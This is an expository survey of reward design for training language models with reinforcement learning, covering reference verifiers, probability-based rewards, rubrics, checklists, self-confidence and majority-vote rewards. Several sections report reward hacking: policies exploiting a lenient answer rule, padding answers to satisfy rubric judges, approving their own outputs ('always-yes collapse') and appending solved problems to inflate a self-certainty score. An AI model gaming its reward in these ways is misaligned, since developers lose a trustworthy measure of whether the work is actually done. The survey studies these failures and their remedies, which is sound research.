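Different models give nearly the same verdicts when they can see an expert's answer. Su and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-4o using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa exceeded 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 across the college subjects. This suggests that comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than judging it unaided, though it doesn't prove the verdicts are accurate, because two models can share a mistake. Experts write reference answers instead of grading rollouts, but each new question still needs a reference.

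A 72-billion-parameter verifier is expensive to run on every rollout. Su and colleagues therefore saved 160,000 of its verdicts from a training run and taught a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them, with no human labelling of verdicts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each dataset, with these results for one optimiser:

| Training | School mathematics | College subjects |
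|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Rule-based reward | 57.2% | 24.2% |
| 7B verifier, binary reward | 62.5% | 27.3% |
| 7B verifier, soft reward | 62.2% | 31.2% |

The soft reward's advantage on college subjects was 1.9 points with a second optimiser and disappeared with a third. The verifier's advantage over rules was more consistent and grew with more data. As the number of training questions increased from 20,000 to 100,000, the score on college subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule accepted any response containing the reference text, so the policy may have learned to exploit it.

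The test somewhat favoured the smaller verifier, because Qwen2.5-72B graded the final answers and had also supplied the verdicts the verifier learned from. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with GPT-4o, which makes a large distortion less likely.

### General-Reasoner

For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected reference answers from the web. They started with about 5 million instructions, returned to the web pages these came from, and kept questions with a clearly identifiable human-written answer. Google's Gemini models picked out about a million with short answers, then attempted each remaining candidate eight times. Ma and colleagues dropped the questions that Gemini always got right and those it always got wrong. Dropping the ones it always got wrong removes garbled questions, but probably also some of the hardest good ones. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects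 including physics, finance and history.

Their verifier has only 1.5 billion parameters and writes out some reasoning before its verdict. In one example, the reference is 4.9 J and the model answers 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of work in different units. The rule-based checker rejects the answer, but the verifier accepts it. Among 50,000 answers that Gemini considered correct, the verifier accepted 78.7% and the rule-based checker only 22.2%. These figures don't show how many wrong answers each accepts. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) reports experiments in which written reasoning substantially improved scientific verification, where one answer often has several equivalent forms.

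Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, from 47.7% to 58.9%. The gains were 17.0 points in chemistry and 16.6 in mathematics, but only 6.6 in law. Training on only the mathematical questions reached 56.9%, so much of the improvement did not require the broader data. The other subjects mattered more on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test in 285 disciplines, where the model scored 26.7% before training, 29.8% after training on mathematics alone, and 34.2% after training on the full set.

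The verifier improved results less than its acceptance rate suggests. In matched runs of 120 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro when trained with the verifier and 58.1% when trained with the rule.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference

A developer can also use the reference without any verifier. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, let the policy write its reasoning $z$, replace its answer with the reference $a$, and measure how probable the policy finds that reference:

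$$r(z) = \pi_\theta(a\mid q,z)$$

Suppose a rollout on the primes question lists the eight primes correctly, and the policy would then write 8 with probability 0.96. An exact answer check would give a reward of 1 in 96% of samples and 0 in the rest. This method, called VeriFree, uses the probability itself as the reward, so it gives 0.96 every time. If the reasoning counts 1 as a prime, the probability of writing 8, and therefore the reward, might be 0.05. When only one answer string is correct, the two rewards have the same average, but VeriFree's updates are less noisy because it calculates the chance of a correct answer instead of sampling an answer.

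Like the answer check, VeriFree rewards flawed reasoning that happens to lead to 8. But the policy can't raise this reward just by becoming more confident in a wrong answer, as it can with confidence rewards that use no reference.

One part of the update makes useful reasoning more likely. The other makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, and is weighted by the reward. Some earlier methods gave this second part a fixed weight of 1. They would teach the policy to write the reference answer, 8, even after reasoning that had counted nine primes, which weakens the link between reasoning and answer. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is why those methods did worse than ordinary answer checking.

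The VeriFree experiments used about 61,000 of General-Reasoner's questions, all with answers shorter than seven tokens, and used General-Reasoner's verifier for comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier. On SuperGPQA, the scores were 38.0% and 37.1%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the MMLU-Pro scores were 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree therefore roughly matches the verifier without the memory and computation that a second model needs.

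This method needs a reference answer for every question, as the verifier does, and is more sensitive to how that answer is written. If the reference is 1/2 and the reasoning leads to 0.5, the policy may give the reference a low probability. Adding equivalent answers to a set of mathematics questions improved results slightly.

### Why long answers are a problem

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each token in a 100-token reference has probability 0.8, the product is about $2\times10^{-10}$. Even excellent reasoning therefore receives almost no reward, and one unexpected synonym can change the reward more than a mistake in the reasoning.

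Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the average token probability instead and subtract $r_0$, the score that the reference gets when the policy answers without reasoning:

$$r = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid q,z,a_{<t}), \qquad \hat r = \mathrm{clip}(r-r_0,\,0,\,1)$$

If the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063 and their average is 0.537. Raising the unlikely first token's probability to 0.05 increases the product fivefold, to 0.0315, but raises the average only to 0.550. If the score without reasoning is 0.40, subtracting it from the averages gives final rewards of 0.137 and 0.150.

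GRPO cancels a constant offset such as $r_0$, so the useful part is the clipping, which gives zero reward to reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely than it is without reasoning. RLPR also skips questions on which all rollouts get similar rewards.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. It averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for rule-based rewards, 52.0% for General-Reasoner and 49.4% for VeriFree. VeriFree's result conflicts somewhat with Zhou and colleagues' finding that it matches a verifier, but the models and training data differed. VeriFree was also sensitive to the prompt, and one template lowered its score by 8 points in a test on a smaller model.

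The clearest evidence for averaging is that performance dropped without it. Using the product as the reward instead, with no limit on answer length, lowered the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. This was below the untrained model's 41.4%.

Averaging makes long references usable, but they are still not very informative. If a 50-token explanation contains one decisive number, that number determines only a fiftieth of the score. Most of the other tokens are easy to predict from the preceding words, regardless of the reasoning. Many good essays also share few words with the reference, so a list of requirements is more useful for scoring them than a reference answer.

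### Writing and scoring a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. For each question, a model saw a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could assess separately. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

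For the task of explaining to a ten-year-old why 1 is not a prime, a short rubric might be:

- Essential: says that a prime has exactly two divisors and 1 has only one.
- Important: gives an example of a small prime.
- Optional: suggests a number for the child to test.
- Pitfall: avoids claiming that 1 can be divided by other whole numbers.

A judge marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

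$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weights add up to 2.9. A reply that only gives the reason and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. A friendly reply with an example and a number to test, but no reason, also scores 0.66. Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge to decide how much a missing reason matters.

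Qwen2.5-7B trained on this single rating scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than when trained on a judge's rating without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%. A fixed set of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

A separate experiment on 3,500 HealthBench prompts tested how much of the human work was necessary:

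| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

A model can apparently write the rubric as well as a person can if it is given a good answer. Rubrics written without one were barely better than giving the judge the reference directly. The annotation still needed is mostly the reference, which in these datasets came from experts or stronger models. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's errors. The GPQA result avoids this problem because its answers can be checked exactly.

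### Checklists without a reference

Some prompts state their own requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 56,339 such prompts into checklists of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight per prompt. The checklist for "write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word 'travel'" has three items, and a response that meets two of them gets a reward of 2/3.

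Averaging a judge's verdicts on $K$ checklist items reduces noise. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, or about 0.04 for six items, while a single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of 0.25. Averaging also introduces a bias, because an incomplete response now receives some reward. Dash and colleagues show that a checklist gives a more accurate update when the judge is good at recognising satisfied items and the reward for incomplete work stays small. Correlated errors weaken this advantage because averaging does not cancel them.

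They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on IFEval, which uses exact rules to check whether responses follow instructions:

| Reward | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9% |
| Checklist, 20B judge | 84.2% |
| One overall verdict, 20B judge | 80.8% |
| Checklist, 120B judge | 85.0% |
| One overall verdict, 120B judge | 85.6% |
| Exact rules | 88.9% |

The checklist helped the smaller judge but not the larger one. The quality of the checklist also mattered. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, the result at step 200 was 75.1% using checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% using DeepSeek-R1's, and 85.9% using the true requirements. Because every requirement in this experiment could be checked exactly, Dash and colleagues could measure the judge's errors precisely, but the results are only indirect evidence about essays or medical advice.

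In Soft-SVeRL, the self-verifying version, the policy is also the judge, so it can raise its reward by approving more of its own answers. Without safeguards it did so, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1% in 400 steps, a failure that Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". They added training on labelled verdicts, recent examples from the policy, and a penalty for approving items in failed responses. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Self-verification removes the external judge during training, but it still needs a set of correct item-level labels to keep the judge accurate.

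### How policies exploit rubrics

A response can satisfy a rubric only superficially. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with one of two judges, either GPT-4o-mini, which was the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then rechecked the verdicts. The researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met in the last 25 steps but that all three models rejected.

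With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. HealthBench scores with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain, while scores with the stronger judge kept improving. Exploitation also grew in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

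The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fall into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response never stated. In 29.4%, the response addressed the right topic but did not make the required point. For example, a judge might credit a reply about primes that mentions divisors without saying how many a prime has. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors.

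Training with a better judge does not fix a poor rubric. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward including something. A model can easily meet such criteria by adding material, but longer answers have more room for false claims.

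### Attempts to repair rubric rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. It closely followed the three models' assessment, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and usually stopped shrinking near the point where real progress stopped. The weak judge's reward kept rising past that point, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

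Other fixes change the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes criteria during training, which should make it harder for the model to rely on any one of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with groups of criteria that a response must satisfy together. In the primes example, the criteria for the reason and the pitfall could form one group, so a friendly reply without the reason would no longer get partial credit for avoiding the mistake.

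*MetaRubric* (2026) tests a judge by deleting the passage that supports a criterion and having the judge score again, and sometimes the judge still awards the credit. One such error can reverse an update. Suppose a rollout scores 0.7 in a group of eight whose average is 0.6. Removing an undeserved 0.2 lowers its score to 0.5 and the average to 0.575, so its advantage changes from positive to negative. MetaRubric rewards only supported content and revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors.

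These repairs address errors in the judge or in how criteria are combined. They can't supply an important requirement that nobody has thought of. To add it to the rubric, its writers need some evidence of what went wrong.

### When the source may be wrong

Everyday factual questions often come with web pages instead of an expert's answer, and the pages can mislead. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that lists 1949 as the publication year of the novel *1984*. An answer that George Orwell wrote the novel in 1949 seems to match the document, but he wrote it in 1948. A verifier that uses the document as its reference would reward the mistake.

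Annotators labelled every sentence of each answer twice, first for agreement with the documents and then for factual correctness, and gave a short reason for the second label. A reward model trained on these labels learned to make both judgements in the same order. Its F1 score for finding incorrect sentences was 0.34, compared with 0.26 for a model trained on whole-answer scores and 0.32 for one trained on correctness labels alone. Errors were hard to detect partly because they were rare, with about 87% of the answers labelled correct. The method also requires considerable human work, since a ten-sentence answer needs twenty labels and ten written reasons, whereas a question with a trusted reference needs one answer.

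## Can a model's own confidence or agreement serve as the reward?

Collecting even one trusted answer per question becomes expensive over thousands of questions. An intrinsic reward avoids this cost because a program can compute it from the policy's own probabilities or samples. This relies on the fact that language models tend to be more confident in their answers, and repeat them more often, when the answers are right.

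### Certainty

At each position in a response, the policy gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Certainty rewards are higher when a few tokens take most of the probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several versions. With $p_t$ as the distribution at position $t$ of a rollout $o$, three of them are

$$r_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t), \qquad r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t H(p_t), \qquad r_{\text{prob}} = \prod_t p_t(o_t).$$

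The first measure of confidence is self-certainty, the distance between the model's token distribution and the uniform distribution $U$, which makes every token equally likely. The second is negative token entropy, where the entropy $H$ measures how spread out the probabilities are. The third is the probability of the whole sequence.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the self-certainty is 0.43. If they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.17 and the self-certainty rises to 2.08. Both measures use the whole distribution, whereas sequence probability uses only the tokens the policy samples. Sequence probability also shrinks with length, as it does for long reference answers, so it favours short responses.

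None of the three formulas uses the correct answer, so on the primes question, a rollout that counts 1 as a prime with high confidence can score higher than a less confident one that reaches the correct answer, 8.

### Agreement

Agreement rewards compare the policy's samples with one another. The simplest is a majority vote, which treats the most common answer as if it were the reference:

$$r(o_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = \arg\max_a \#\{j : a_j = a\}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

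where $a_i$ is the final answer of rollout $i$. On the primes question, the vote picks 9, so the four rollouts that say 9 get an advantage of +1 and the rest, including all three correct ones, get −1.

A softer version groups answers with the same meaning and rewards each rollout with its group's share of the samples. The rewards are 0.5 for the 9s, 0.375 for the 8s and 0.125 for the 7, and the advantages are +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. The update still discourages the correct answer, 8, but much less than it discourages the 7. Grouping by meaning also works for short phrases worded differently. Neither version suits essays, because independent essays rarely reach a common answer. R-Zero and similar systems also apply the vote to questions that a model writes itself.

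### The early gains

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models by majority vote on the same questions they were going to be tested on, without the answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, 64 sampled responses voted on the answer, and 32 of them went into the update. These are some of the scores before and after training, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
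|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

A model trained to copy its own majority vote can become more accurate than that vote was before training. On AMC, another competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average single attempt after training scored more than 20 points above its original majority vote. The vote is repeated throughout training, so its answers can improve along with the policy. On MATH-500, training on votes worked nearly as well as training on the true answers.

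Zuo and colleagues also ask why the method works on AIME, where the vote was right on only 37% of questions at the start. They point out that 92% of the individual rewards were nevertheless correct. For example, if eight rollouts are all wrong, with two ending in 9 and the rest in six other numbers, six of the eight rewards are still correct because only the 9s are wrongly rewarded. This explanation seems incomplete, because GRPO gives the two 9s an advantage of +1.73 and every other rollout a negative one, so the only answer it reinforces is wrong. Progress towards correct answers must come from questions where the vote is right, or from general improvements in how the model responds.

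Self-certainty training gave comparable results. The method that Zhao and colleagues substituted for GRPO's answer check is called Intuitor, and they describe the general approach as reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and on two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
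|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with self-certainty as the reward gave slightly worse results on mathematics than training with true answers, but clearly better results on code, which none of these runs had trained on. The model also learned faster at first with self-certainty, reaching 81.1% on GSM8K after ten updates, compared with 75.8% with true answers. Wen, Yu and colleagues repeated the self-certainty run in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) and found similar gains in mathematics and code. But their score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 36.9% to 24.5%, where Zhao and colleagues had found no change.

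Some of these improvements reflect poor starting scores. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.2% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems in Zhao and colleagues' setup because it answered the chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Self-certainty training raised its score to 71.1%. The model must already have been able to do the arithmetic, and training got it to respond properly. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.1% on GSM8K, below the 67.9% scored by the 3-billion-parameter version.

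The TTRL results have a similar problem. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, a small Qwen mathematics model scored 25.9% and averaged 2,339 tokens per response, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% and averaged 624 tokens. Many of the original responses probably ran on until they hit the limit. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since that requires no training.

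### Sharpening

Why should a model improve by agreeing with itself? He and colleagues answer with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With a majority-vote reward, responses that end in the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and the others gain nothing. If the majority answer has probability $p$, one full round of optimisation takes it to

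$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

On the primes question, the wrong answer, 9, starts at 50%. With $\beta = 1$, it rises to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds, while the correct answer, 8, falls from 37.5% to 20%, 9% and 4%. Each update in real training moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. He et al. prove that the policy ends up giving only the initial majority answer if the majority never changes and each update increases its share.

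The derivation measures drift from the current policy, which changes in every round. A fixed reference would stop the process at 73% in this example. In practice, the penalty is often too weak for a fixed reference to help. Zhao and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 0.005, which makes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ equal to $e^{200}$ and allows near certainty even with a fixed reference.

He et al. extend the analysis to the certainty rewards and conclude that all of them sharpen the policy's initial preferences. Sharpening helps if the model's preferred answers are mostly right, since it turns a 60% chance of answering correctly into near certainty, but it does harm if they are mostly wrong. This resembles the sharpening account of ordinary RLVR, except that an answer key can reward a rare correct rollout, whereas a majority vote penalises it.

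The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, using an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and its confidence grew. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. But sharpening could also help on other problems. After training on six problems where the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong, the model learned to solve two others it had previously failed.

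### Rise, then fall

On a larger scale, He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as the reward signal and once with true answers. Training on votes at first matched or beat training on true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Tuning the temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts mostly changed when accuracy fell. With the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed at about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

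The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. Sequence probability made answers very short, as expected, because adding tokens can only lower a sequence's probability or leave it unchanged. The entropy rewards led to repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average entropy.

Zhao and colleagues reported that self-certainty resisted reward hacking during their run when the scorer was the current policy. When the scorer was a frozen copy of the original model, the policy learned by about the 100th update to append an extra problem it had already solved, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. Results from He and colleagues suggest that updating the scorer does not prevent the slower decline. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also questions whether average self-certainty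 can sustain its gains, and replaces it with comparisons between rollouts at different levels of certainty.

The reward keeps rising even as accuracy falls, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training. Finding the point where accuracy peaks takes at least a small set of questions with known answers, which weakens the claim that these methods need no annotation.

### Small sets and test time

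He et al. found that reward hacking depended on the number of training problems. They trained on random subsets for 600 updates each, with majority voting as the reward. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. Across three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

The researchers suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour mainly on those problems and leaves the rest of its behaviour alone. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. In an extreme test, they chose 32 problems on which the majority vote was nearly always wrong. Training raised agreement on those wrong answers, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

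Test-time training fits within this limit because a test often has few questions. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and AIME 2024 scores improved too. This may help explain why TTRL worked so well. A developer with a small batch of unlabelled questions could use the method too, but the gain on that batch doesn't show how the model would do after training on thousands of questions.

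He and colleagues also define the Model Collapse Step, the update at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards match the true ones. Across seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary RLVR with true answers. The collapse runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for the RLVR runs, so they could be a way to choose a base model with less compute. The training needs no true answers, but checking the rewards does, although He and colleagues say that the measurement doesn't need them. Seven models are also a small sample for a general rule.

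### Why more problems can cause collapse

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why 512 problems are worse than 128. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that problems affect one another because they share the model's parameters. Some parameters mainly affect one problem, while others move all answers the same way, for example towards a particular number or a short reply.

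Ding's model gives each of $N$ problems two possible answers. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the first answer to problem $i$ and $z_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ its log-odds. With three samples per vote, the average push towards the answer that the policy already prefers is

$$F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1).$$

It is zero at $p_i = 0.5$, where neither answer leads, and vanishes again near certainty. Each $z_i$ is the sum of a problem-specific parameter and a shared one with strength $\lambda$, so under training with step size $\eta$ it changes at the rate

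$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems. The first term is local sharpening. It slows as $N$ grows because each problem appears in fewer updates. The second term is a common drift, which doesn't slow, because every problem contributes to the shared parameter.

If the model favours one answer on half the problems and the other answer on the rest, their contributions to the drift cancel. But random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance, and the drift amplifies it while most problems are undecided, with $p_i$ between 0.21 and 0.79. Once problems move outside that range, they resist the drift. With few problems, local sharpening settles each one before the drift grows large, but with many, the drift has time to pull them all to the same answer. The runs by He and colleagues are consistent with this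 explanation, since 600 updates of 32 problems visit each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about 38 times in a set of 512.

The tipping point is approximately

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the initial confidence in log-odds, and $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$. Doubling the strength of the shared parameter cuts the critical number of problems to about a quarter. A more confident starting model can handle more problems, and in this simple model one that starts outside the undecided range never collapses.

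Ding tested the formula in simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, initial preferences of about 62% and the numerator fitted to the simulations, the formula gives a critical number of about 510, compared with 536 in the simulations. Above that number, accuracy fell from 80% to chance (50%), while the majority-vote reward reached 0.999. The closeness to He and colleagues' 512 is a coincidence of the chosen settings, because the critical number ranged from 60 to 5,750 as $\lambda$ varied.

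The other test used a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse completely, and restoring it caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism. However, the numerical predictions matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, partly because the network's shared parameters changed during training. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so nobody can yet use the formula to choose a safe number of mathematics problems.

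### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Random rewards are not the only poor rewards that improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao, Li and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards*, tried several and measured the change on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers only | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The majority-vote reward does nearly as well as a reward based on true answers, but only 3.0 points better than a reward for wrong answers and 5.7 better than one assigned by coin toss. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the vote being right. Since other model families gain little from wrong-answer or random rewards, Shao and colleagues warn against judging a method on Qwen alone.

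Clipping may explain why Qwen improves with random rewards. These rewards are the same on average for every rollout, so without clipping the updates should roughly cancel. *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping biases the updates towards whatever the model already does often. Gupta and Joshi note that for Qwen this includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping bias too small to explain the gains, and argues that clipping mainly makes the model's outputs less varied.

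Memorisation may also explain the gains from poor rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards quickly ruined it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that poor rewards cause Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

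But memorised questions can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens, accuracy on real held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training questions contained nothing to solve or remember, so the updates must have made the model more likely to use a skill it already had.

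This makes many label-free results hard to interpret. A convincing result would include a random-reward run, a model outside the Qwen family, and test questions written after the model's training data was collected. Some results meet some of these conditions. Majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 by 15.1 points. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards led to collapse, while self-certainty kept improving the model.

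In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B separately with four different rewards. The model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 71.7% with true answers, 71.1% with majority voting, 71.5% with semantic grouping, and 72.2% with a reward for how the steps of reasoning connect, which does not depend on the final answer. Because such different rewards produced scores within 1.1 points of one another, much of the gain probably comes from something they share.

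### Better votes

Most remedies keep the majority vote but try to give it less weight when it is likely to be wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each question and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Moderately common answers were unpredictable and caused many of the false rewards, so the paper recommends using them less. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

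*Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* gives more weight to votes from rollouts with steadier confidence. If the four 9s on the primes question have a weight of 0.5 each and the three 8s have 0.8 each, then 8 wins by 2.4 to 2.0. The method also reduces the reward when the most confident rollout disagrees with the winner. The method corrects a wrong majority only if the correct minority is more confident, so if a model confidently counts 1 as a prime, training would still reinforce the answer 9.

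*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, which adds evidence from outside the model. For the primes question, a few lines of code would show that 9 is wrong, no matter how many rollouts agreed on it. The method can correct a confident error, but it needs an environment that can run the check.

*SpeCal* (2026) keeps the reward unchanged and adjusts unreliable advantages. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses outcome masking, which raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy from 53.0% to 64.4% and finished at 63.7%. In the same setting, three reward models that scored the reasoning steps led to collapse within 30 to 40 updates, with final accuracies between 0% and 2.2%, so adding a model doesn't guarantee stability. Outcome masking avoided collapse in this run, but the result doesn't show that it would do so in a longer one.

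Ding tried to remove the cause of this failure by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. The small Transformer stopped giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another rule that balanced the answers but had nothing to do with the task.

### Self-verification and a second model

He and colleagues had the policy check its answers instead of counting how often each one appeared. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression is hard, but checking one takes only a short calculation. The policy judged its own solutions to 4,000 puzzles, which worked much better than an entropy reward. Its judgements became less accurate around update 200, as it began to exploit them, but then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version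 of Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% to above 80%. The base version learned with only one of two checking prompts.

He et al. call this an external reward because an expression's correctness is determined by arithmetic. But the policy still does the checking, and self-checking isn't safe in general. In Dash et al.'s experiments on following instructions, a policy that judged itself learned to approve almost everything. Also, a short program could check every Countdown answer perfectly.

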